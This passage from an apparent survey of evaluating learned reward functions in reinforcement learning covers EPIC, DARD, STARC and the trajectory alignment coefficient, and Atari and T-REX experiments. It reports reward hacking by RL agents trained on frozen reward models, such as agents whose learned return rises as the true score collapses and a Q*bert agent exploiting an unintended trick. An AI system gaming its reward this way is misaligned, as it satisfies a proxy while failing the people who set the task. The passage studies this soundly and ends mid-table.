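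A random test set has the same weakness. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a test measures a reward's accuracy only on the test set's own distribution of transitions, and that training an agent on the reward necessarily changes the distribution of transitions.

Even with perfect coverage, comparing two rewards number by number can also mislead. The parcel reward and its shaped version differ by up to 2, so the formula allows a regret of 40 with γ = 0.9, although the actual regret is zero. Conversely, a reward of 0.001 per delivery and a reward of −0.001 per delivery never differ by more than 0.002, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. A sensible distance between rewards has to remove shaping and scale before comparing them.

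### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which is zero for equivalent rewards. It first removes shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random and independently of each other, and E is the average over these draws. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the reward of the transition and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The term with s′ cancels the potential of the new state in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

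The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if they are exact opposites. It ignores scale. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 when the correlation is 0, and 1 for opposites.

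A flawed reward for the parcel example illustrates the calculation. This reward is 1 whenever the robot ends a step at the shop, including when it waits there. A robot trained on this reward makes one delivery and then stays at the shop, with a regret of 4.26. The table lists the three rewards for each move and their standard forms, with γ = 0.9 and both places equally likely in the random draws.

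| Move | True reward | Shaped version | Flawed reward | Standard form, true and shaped | Standard form, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.5 |
| Depot to shop | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.5 |
| Stay at shop | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.225 | 0.5 |

Under the true reward, a delivery has a reward of 1, and the average reward is 0 for leaving the shop, 0.5 for leaving the depot and 0.25 overall. The standard form is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. Under the shaped version, the delivery has a reward of −0.8 and the same averages are 1.1, −0.4 and 0.35, so the standard form is also −0.8 + 0.99 + 0.4 − 0.315 = 0.275.

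In standard form, the true reward has a correlation of 1 with its shaped version, so their distance is 0. Its correlation with the flawed reward is 0.10, which gives a distance of 0.67. Without converting to standard form, the flawed reward would have seemed closer to the true reward than the shaped version, because the true reward's raw values have a correlation of −0.65 with the harmless shaped version and 0.58 with the harmful flawed reward.

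Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is again a coverage ratio. At every time step, the best policy for either reward can make each transition at most K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. The theorem guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but its upper bound on regret is very loose. For the flawed parcel reward, the bound is over 200, while the best possible return is 5.26.

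### What EPIC predicted about trained agents

Gleave and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulated maze, where a moving point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models on artificial data generated from the true reward: one by regression, one from comparisons, and two with AIRL, the imitation method that trains a discriminator. One AIRL model took only the state as input, and the other also took the action. They then trained new agents on each reward with PPO, a policy-gradient method, so the returns are indirect evidence about value-based learners. The hand-made "mirage" reward equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

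| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, mixed data | True return | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

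Among the four learned rewards, small distances went with good agents and large distances with bad ones, even after the researchers moved the wall. But none of the four distances fell between 0.07 and 0.4, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would do with a reward at a distance of 0.2.

The measured distance between the mirage reward and the true reward depends heavily on the choice of data. A random policy rarely reaches the mirage, so on its transitions the mirage reward looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards do. On an expert's transitions the distance is 0.00005, because the expert goes straight to the goal. The error showed up only on a mixture of random and expert transitions.

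EPIC does not depend on the environment, which is useful if the environment may change later. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same best policy. If it sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes a safer path worth taking. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which reveals a difference that would not show up in agents trained on the grid without slipping.

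The calculation needs a true reward, or a trusted substitute, to compare with. If neither exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different data or methods and looking for clusters, because a result that several methods reach is more likely to be right. However, models trained on the same biased labels could also form a cluster.

### DARD and impossible transitions

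EPIC samples the old and new states independently, so it evaluates the reward model on transitions that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written formula may handle such a case, but a neural network has not been trained on anything like it, so its output is close to arbitrary. These outputs then enter the averages in EPIC's standard form.

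Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to choose the states in those averages:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one that it can reach from s′ in one step. The formula still cancels shaping, and the method's second step is the same Pearson distance as in EPIC. The transitions in the last term, from S′ to S″, may still be impossible, but both states are near the original transition, so the reward model is less likely to be badly wrong on them.

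Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls the agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher a robot arm reaches for a target. The distances in the table are computed from transitions produced by random actions. Agents trained on the true reward had a return of 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

| Task and reward model | DARD distance | EPIC distance | True return |
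|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

EPIC put both Bouncing Balls models almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, although both produced good agents. In Reacher it ranked the two models in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances were close, at 0.050 and 0.064, although one agent did as well as with the true reward and the other earned less than half as much. A control supports the explanation about impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. Its DARD distance was 0 in both tasks, and its EPIC distances were 0.64 and 0.53.

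DARD therefore needs a model of the environment as well as a true reward and a choice of data. A learned model worked nearly as well as the simulator in most cases, but on expert data in Reacher, small errors in the predicted states made the rewards look closer than they were. DARD also becomes unreliable when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves a millimetre per step and its reward is the distance to the goal. Subtracting the neighbours' rewards then leaves little besides the reward model's noise. Because DARD assumes that the environment will stay the same, it also lacks EPIC's protection against later changes to the environment.

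### STARC

Neither of these distances removes redistribution, the third harmless change, or has a guarantee in both directions. Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) to fix both problems. Each distance is computed by canonicalising the two rewards, normalising them, and measuring how far apart the results are.

The first step picks one representative for all the rewards that shaping and redistribution can turn into each other. One way to do this uses the value function V of any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random:

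c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

The average is over the states S′ that can follow action a. The result is how much better it is to take a and then follow the fixed policy than to follow that policy from the start. In the parcel example, a robot that moves or stays at random has a value of 2.75 at the depot and 2.25 at the shop, so a delivery gets 1 + 0.9 × 2.25 − 2.75 = 0.275. This matches EPIC's standard form because every move between the two places is possible and the random policy makes them all equally often.

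The second step divides each canonical reward by its size, for example the square root of the sum of its squared values. The third measures the distance between the two results. For the true and flawed parcel rewards, this distance is 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 2. Skalse and Abate halve the distance to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result is 0.67, the same as EPIC.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. If the distance is d, two further theorems limit the damage from both sides. Suppose training on the learned reward moves the agent from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ with at least as high a learned return. The loss of true return is then at most

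J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (highest possible J − lowest possible J) · d

where U is a constant. The second theorem is that some such change of policy loses at least L times the same range times d, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by limited factors.

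Both theorems concern the worst case over all pairs of policies, including pairs of bad policies that a competent learner would never end up with. A large distance proves that some harmful change of policy exists, but training may not lead to it.

### The case against EPIC's guarantee

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's theorem compares the regret with the size of the reward over all transitions, when it should use the difference in return between the best and worst policies. The size of the reward can be enormous even when that difference is tiny. For example, two rewards might agree on huge values for impossible transitions and disagree about every possible one. The shared values dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance can be close to zero even though an agent trained on one reward gets the worst possible return under the other. EPIC's theorem still holds, but because its bound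 grows with the size of the reward, it is too loose to rule out any regret that could occur.

EPIC also lacks a lower limit on regret. Gleave and colleagues had already explained why no distance can provide one for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return and the regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by taking the environment into account. DARD also takes the environment into account, but Skalse and colleagues construct a small environment in which two rewards agree on every possible transition and still have a positive DARD distance, because DARD's last term still includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a limit on regret for DARD.

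Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they calculated the regret between the two best policies and correlated it with the distance. With the square root of summed squares as the norm, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Using sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm could matter more than the choice of method, since EPIC's standard form had a correlation of only 0.052 with an unsuitable pair of norms. The experiment used no learned rewards, so it leaves out the errors on unfamiliar transitions that made EPIC less reliable for them.

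### When the environment is large

A computer can calculate STARC exactly in a small environment, but in a large one it has to estimate V with a neural network and the rest from samples. Skalse and colleagues tested this with five hand-made rewards in Reacher. On the scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order was right, but the numbers were far too high, probably because the estimate adds up absolute values, so errors cannot cancel. An estimate of 0.9 is therefore informative only when compared with other estimates from the same environment.

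Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, also object that learning a value function can take about as much computation as training an agent, which these distances were meant to avoid. The STARC paper replies that the policy stays fixed, so the network only has to evaluate it, not improve it.

EPIC and DARD need less computation, but Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that both become inaccurate when the data contain only a small share of the possible transitions. A grid of 10 by 10 squares has at least 10,000 combinations of old and new state, and an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The averages that should cancel shaping are then computed only from the transitions in the data, so part of the shaping remains. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standard form to reduce this error. In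 tests that included StarCraft II and medical records, SRRD was better than the older distances at recognising rewards that came from the same agent, which is a different task from predicting regret.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

All of these distances require a true reward that a program can evaluate. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a measure that needs only a person's preferences between trajectories, which are records of what an agent did. Their trajectory alignment coefficient compares those preferences with the order of the trajectories' returns under the reward being checked:

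coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In their example, a reward gives a safe drive a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe drive and a 10 percent chance of a crash, so its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If the reward had tied the gamble with staying parked, the coefficient would have been 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91.

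Scaling never changes the coefficient. In tasks that never end, shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. If the starts differ, shaping can reverse the order of the returns. When the parcel robot goes back and forth, its true return is 5.26 from the depot and 4.74 from the shop. Shaping leaves the depot return at 5.26 but raises the shop return to 6.74. Correlating the returns of whole episodes, as researchers often do in scatter plots, is also affected by shaping when starting states vary. Gleave and colleagues measured a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards this way in a task with random starting positions.

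Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who were asked to pick the better reward function from each of several pairs for a small grid task about finding food and water. The researchers determined which reward was better by training agents on each with Q-learning and two related value-based methods. Participants picked the better reward 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. Twelve well-chosen trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200.

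Such a small sample is not always enough. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested how well the coefficient predicted preferences between trained agents in a racing game, using up to 400 comparisons. The coefficient was reliable only above a certain number of comparisons, and the automated design runs had collected only 10 per round, for at most four rounds.

### The coefficient in 2026

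A second study tested the coefficient on a harder task. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. An expert had labelled pairs of landings, and all participants could see the returns their weights gave to 15 of those pairs. Six participants also saw the coefficient. SAC agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other five participants' rewards. The standard error of the 20 percent figure is also 20 percentage points, which with five people means that one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. The difference is encouraging, but it depends on very few people.

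Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a loss for training reward models. The loss is 1 minus the average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, α sets the steepness, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. Like the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry formula, this tanh does not limit the agent's rewards. Labels that strongly contradict the reward model barely change it. If the returns differ by 5 in the opposite direction to the label, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.99, while the slope of this loss with α = 1 is 0.0002. That helps if the label is a mistake, but if the label is correct, the reward model learns almost nothing from it.

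The new loss did about as well as the usual one, or somewhat better, with human preferences and SAC agents. The success rate in the landing task was 70 percent with the new loss and 50 percent with the usual one, a difference that could be due to chance. In Hopper, the true returns were 1,011 and 991, while agents trained on the true reward reached 2,540. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with a variant of SAC, the average lap time fell from 277.7 to 270.7 seconds. Once a reward model has been trained on the coefficient, a high value on the same comparisons is not independent evidence, so checking the model requires new trajectories.

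Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, evaluated rewards with the coefficient instead of by training agents. They had language models design rewards for three simulations where training takes a lot of computation (pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic), and compared each reward with a known true reward on 500 trajectories. For one version of the insulin task, a reward learned from a language model's preferences had a coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly. They prefer the coefficient to an agent's return partly because it accounts for all the trajectories, not only those with the highest learned return.

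This is also its main weakness as a substitute for training. Every pair counts equally, but an agent looks for the highest return. Suppose a learned reward orders 499 of the 500 trajectories correctly but puts the worst one first. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order, and the coefficient is 0.992, but an agent that maximises this reward would aim for the worst trajectory. The 500 trajectories in the study also came from agents in training on the true reward, so they may not include the behaviour that an agent would discover by maximising the learned reward.

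## Simulations that hide the true reward from the agent

Researchers can use a simulation to find out what an agent will do with a learned reward, which the distance between the learned and true rewards does not reveal. The game or simulator computes the true reward at every step, but the program gives the agent only the learned reward and saves the true one for evaluation. After training, the agent's true return shows how well the labels, the reward model and the learner worked together. A low return does not show which of them failed, and a high return can have causes other than a good reward model.

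### How the true reward can leak

Atari games display the score on screen, so a reward model that takes the screen as input could learn to predict reward from the digits instead of from the play. Ibarz and colleagues therefore covered the score with a black background. In their work on T-REX, Brown and colleagues also hid the number of lives and other displays, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the part of the Enduro dashboard that shows the car's position in the race.

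The end of an episode also gives the agent information, since an agent can do well with an uninformative positive reward if dying stops the rewards. Ibarz and colleagues hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so each game became one continuous episode. In every game except Pong, the labels reflected a penalty for ending the game, which the reward model had to learn. Hiding these events makes a high score better evidence for the reward model, but it also makes some games harder. In Seaquest, the player's submarine must surface for air, and the agent never learned to do so because the extra time for shooting enemies outweighed the small penalty.

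Researchers sometimes deliberately give the agent part of the true reward. In experiments with simulated robots, Brown and colleagues added the simulator's penalty for large joint forces to the learned reward. They checked that an agent trained on this penalty alone did not learn to move forward.

Researchers can also use the true reward when they choose which results to report. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues give the score of the best of three training runs, and identifying that run requires the game score.

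### Scripted labellers

In most of these experiments, a script labels each pair of clips by adding up the true reward over each clip and choosing the one with the higher total. The agent therefore still gets information about the true reward, but only through a limited number of labels. Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 comparisons, each with two 25-step clips. These covered at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7 percent of the agent's 50 million training steps.

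A script answers instantly and costs nothing, so researchers can repeat a run many times. But a script that never makes mistakes is an unrealistic substitute for a person. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the script adjustable faults in their B-Pref benchmark. One version multiplies both clips' true returns by a constant β, then chooses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. If the returns differ by 1, raising β from 1 to 5 increases the share of correct answers from 73 to 99 percent. Another version gives earlier rewards less weight, multiplying each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip, so the first of 50 steps counts only 0.6 percent as much as the last. Other versions skip a pair if neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour, or call two clips equal if their returns are close.

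Lee and colleagues divide the true return of the agent trained on the learned reward by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a result of 1 means that the two agents performed equally well. On the four-legged walking task, the scripts that skipped some pairs of clips or called them equal led to better agents than the perfectly accurate script, which always chose the better clip.

Scripts are still standard in 2026. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses an error-free script for all its main experiments. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) follows B-Pref in adding errors, which change 16 percent of the labels in one setting and 28 percent in another. Real error rates can be higher. *TREND* (2025) found that up to 40 percent of the labels from a vision-language model were wrong, close to the 50 percent expected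 from guessing.

### Nine Atari games

The most thorough early test with a value-based learner is the 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues. Their agent used DQfD, the version of DQN that Hester and colleagues designed to learn from human play. For every state in the demonstrations, DQfD adds this term to the usual Q-learning loss:

max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the action the human took, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. If the human's action has a Q-value of 3 and the best alternative has 2.5, the loss is (2.5 + 1) − 3 = 0.5. The loss falls to zero once the Q-value of the human's action exceeds every other action's by at least 1. Without this term, Q-learning on demonstrations would bootstrap from the values of actions the human never tried, for which there are no data.

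An expert player recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to imitate them. The program then ran this agent and collected 500 comparisons between clips of its play to train the first reward model, a convolutional network that takes four frames as input but not the action. The agent then trained for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, with new comparisons and further training of the reward model between rounds. The program standardised the learned reward and recomputed it for every batch drawn from the replay buffer, so the targets never used outdated rewards.

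Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents purely by imitation, to check whether demonstrations alone could produce good scores. Adding comparisons raised scores in every game except Private Eye, where it lowered them sharply. Scores in Private Eye recovered when the program automatically labeled human play as better than the agent's early play. Agents without demonstrations made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge, however many comparisons they received.

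The next table compares the agents that had demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels with the DQfD agents that Hester and colleagues trained on the true reward.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Best human demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 19,844 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 79 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 803 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 99,320 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 34,900 |
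| Pong | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 74,456 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 99,450 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 101,120 |

Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than agents trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. They reached 60 to 80 percent of the true-reward agents' score in Beam Rider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, and a third or less in the other three games. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because the true-reward agents received a reward at every step.

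They also compared DQN, this time without demonstrations, with the policy-gradient agents that Christiano and colleagues had trained a year earlier. With about 3,400 labels, DQN scored 1,400 in Enduro to the older agent's 0, and 7,800 in Q\*bert to its 5,000. In Beam Rider, DQN scored 4,000 and the older agent scored 10,000. With more labels, the older agent was far ahead in Q\*bert. Neither kind of learner was consistently better, so a result with one is a poor guide to how the other will do in a particular game.

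### Four causes of a low score

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a low score. The reward model may fail to fit the labels, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. If people supply the labels, they may also make mistakes or want something other than a high score.

The researchers compared the reward model's loss with the lowest possible loss to check how well the model fit. A pair labelled "equal" has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 even if the prediction is perfect, so if half the pairs are labelled equal, the average loss cannot fall below 0.35. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss came fairly close to this limit. In Enduro it was more than four times the limit, yet the agent played the game well. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so the script often labels one of two nearly identical clips as better because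 of a single point. The reward model missed these small differences but captured important events such as crashes, so a high loss on the labels does not prove that the learned reward is bad.

If a reward model trained on scripted labels agrees well with the game score and the agent still plays badly, the learner is the likely cause. In Breakout, scores depended heavily on whether the agent discovered how to tunnel behind the wall of bricks, which none of the demonstrations showed. The learned return helps to distinguish a failure of the learner from a failure of the reward model. If the learned return and the score both stay low, the agent has failed to maximise the learned reward, but if the learned return rises while the score falls, the reward model is at fault.

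To study the other two causes, Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Agents trained on the contractors' labels did about as well as those trained on scripted labels in most games, better only in Beam Rider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their labels. To test the effect of such mistakes, the researchers added random errors to the scripted labels. Errors at these rates made little difference in most games but did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

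Mistakes therefore do not explain the low scores in Breakout and Pong. The contractors had rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which did not lower the game score, and the agent became passive. This method of separating the causes assumes that human mistakes are random, as the script's were, but people are probably more likely to make mistakes on clips that are hard to judge.

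More recent comparisons of scripted and human labels had similar results. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones over seven datasets. Most of the differences on individual datasets were small compared with the variation between runs, but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 with human labels. The algorithms in *Subspace Inference* had more difficulty with crowd-sourced labels, perhaps because the annotators had different preferences.

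People's labels can disagree with the true reward without being mistakes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that, when five volunteers compared clips, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true return for some kinds of pair, because the movement in the other looked clumsy. The volunteers could see each clip's true return on the screen and were told to use it only when they were unsure, so their labels reflect both their own judgement and the true reward.

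### Learned reward plotted against true reward

To examine the reward model more directly, Ibarz and colleagues divided a trained agent's play into stretches of 25 steps and plotted each stretch's total learned reward against its total true reward. They repeated this with stretches of 1,000 steps. If the learned reward is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, all the points lie on a rising straight line.

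Most of the reward models trained on scripted labels agreed reasonably well with the score, especially over 1,000 steps. In Q\*bert, the model trained on human labels missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, but it agreed well over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on scripted labels agreed with the score, but the one trained on human labels did not.

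Longer stretches look better partly because they hide errors in timing. Suppose the true reward is 1 for picking up a key, but the reward model gives it ten steps earlier, when the player approaches the key. With stretches of 25 steps, the two rewards fall into different stretches 40 percent of the time. With stretches of 1,000 steps, this happens only 1 percent of the time, and the plot looks almost perfect. Yet an agent could repeatedly approach the key and back away, collecting the learned reward each time without picking it up. Ibarz and colleagues likewise warn that imprecise timing over short stretches leaves a reward model open to hacking.

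A constant added to every reward could also lead an agent to prolong or cut short its episodes. The plots would not reveal this problem, because the stretches have the same length and the constant shifts all the points equally. The choice of data also favors the reward model. For the scripted labels, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the most successful of their runs, and the play came from an agent that had already been trained successfully.

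### Frozen reward models

When the agent and the reward model train together, new labels keep correcting the reward model as the agent changes. A high score therefore shows that training them together worked, but not that the final reward model could train another agent without new labels. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the best run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch.

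Although the new agents had a finished reward model from the start, they did not do significantly better than the jointly trained agents in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The training curves for these three games, from one run each, show the learned return rising while the game score collapses. The new agents were reward hacking, since they had found behaviour that the reward model mistakenly rated highly.

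The result for Montezuma's Revenge is the most instructive, because the reward model trained on scripted labels had agreed well with the score. The plot showing that agreement used the play of a successful agent, and the labels had covered the same behaviour. The new agent started from scratch, took a different path through the game and reached situations where nobody had checked the reward.

Persistent reward hacking appeared only when the reward model was frozen. When the agent and reward model were trained together, the agent's true score sometimes fell for a while as its learned return rose, particularly when the labels contained errors, but it recovered. Once an agent repeats a trick often, clips of it appear in the comparisons, and the labeller can mark them as worse. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that continued feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari games, but this depends on the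 labeller recognising the trick in a clip of less than two seconds. The reward model may also be safe only as long as someone keeps correcting it, and later researchers have used retraining on a fixed reward as a separate test.

### T-REX

T-REX, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, collects all its labels before the agent starts to learn, so nobody can correct the reward later. They aimed to learn from poor demonstrations and do better than any of them. For each of eight Atari games, they saved an agent at 12 stages of its training, recorded one episode at each stage and ranked the 12 episodes by score, which is equivalent to 66 pairwise comparisons.

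The reward model trained on 6,000 pairs of shorter pieces, usually 50 to 100 observations long. Each piece inherited the rank of its episode, so excellent play in a bad game could rank below unremarkable play in a good one. The piece from the better episode never started earlier than the other piece, which encouraged rewards that rise as a game progresses. A new agent then trained on the sigmoid of the learned reward with PPO, which is not value-based.

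Brown and colleagues tested whether the reward model generalized beyond the demonstrations by plotting its predicted return against the true return for whole episodes, including some much better than the best demonstration. The table shows the result next to the agents' scores. The last two columns come from an experiment in which crowd workers compared the same episodes, and include the share of the workers' rankings that matched the game score.

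| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX score | Predicted return follows true return | Accuracy of human rankings | Score with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | well | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | well | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | well | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | poorly | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | poorly | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | poorly | 76% | 66,082 |
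| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | well | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | well | 85% | 1,005 |

In the five games where the predicted return followed the true return, the agent beat the best demonstration. In Hero, the plot correctly indicated a problem, and the agent scored no points.

In Q\*bert, the plot was also poor, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues watched it play and found that it had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board. The game awards points for this trick, and the learned reward happened to encourage it, although no demonstration had shown it. The high score is therefore not evidence that the reward model had learned what makes play good, and a small change to the game's scoring could make the same behaviour worthless.

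Pong shows why beating the demonstrations is a weak standard. The T-REX agent lost by 2 points on average, while the best demonstration lost by 6, so Pong counts among the seven successes. But the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner. All the demonstrations lost, and an agent that loses by less usually keeps the ball in play for longer, so game length predicted a demonstration's rank well. The sigmoid may have made this worse by making the reward positive at every step. The agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues, which received new labels as their play improved, won by 19 points.

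The plots appear to use the reward model's raw output, but the agent received the sigmoid of that output. Applying a sigmoid to each reward can reverse the order of two returns, so even a perfect match between the raw output and the true reward would not guarantee that the agent was maximising the true return.

Brown and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward for the simulated robots, which gives a better idea of how much return was lost. With the best set of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, the best demonstration covered a distance of 90, the T-REX agent 143 and the true-reward agent 199. Predicted and true returns were less closely related for the four-legged Ant. With the better of two sets of demonstrations, the best demonstration covered 55, the T-REX agent 7 and the true-reward agent 182.

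### Precision, recall and FOUNDER

Scatter plots and correlations treat overestimated and underestimated rewards alike, although overestimates usually do more harm. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports several measures that treat the two differently.

FOUNDER trains agents on tasks described in words, such as "run fast clean like a human". It learns a model of the environment from recorded data, converts the description into a goal state in that model, and gives the agent a higher reward when it predicts fewer steps to the goal. The agent is an actor-critic that learns state values instead of a Q-function, so it is not value-based in the sense of DQN or SAC.

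To evaluate the reward, Wang and colleagues took trajectories that they had saved while agents trained with FOUNDER and with competing methods, and calculated four main measures:

- Correlation between the learned and true returns of the trajectories.
- Regret, which is the true return of the best trajectory minus that of the trajectory with the highest learned return. No new agent is trained, so this is only the loss from choosing among existing trajectories.
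- Precision, the share of trajectories that the learned reward classifies as good that really are good.
- Recall, the share of the good trajectories that the learned reward classifies as good.

For precision and recall, a clustering algorithm splits the learned rewards into a high group and a low group, and the true reward determines which trajectories are good.

Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall. Suppose 20 of 100 trajectories are good. One reward model classifies only five as good and is right about all of them, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25. Another classifies all 20 good trajectories and 20 bad ones as good, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The second model has the higher F1 score, which combines the two measures (0.67, against 0.40 for the first). But an agent trained on it may settle on bad behaviour, a risk the first model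 avoids by giving the agent only good behaviour to aim for.

The following table gives averages over seven simulated standing, walking and running tasks. The last column is the agents' true return, with 0 for a random agent and 1 for an expert. GenRL and WM-CLIP are earlier methods that reward similarity to the description.

| Reward | Correlation | Regret | Precision | Recall | Agents' true return |
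|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
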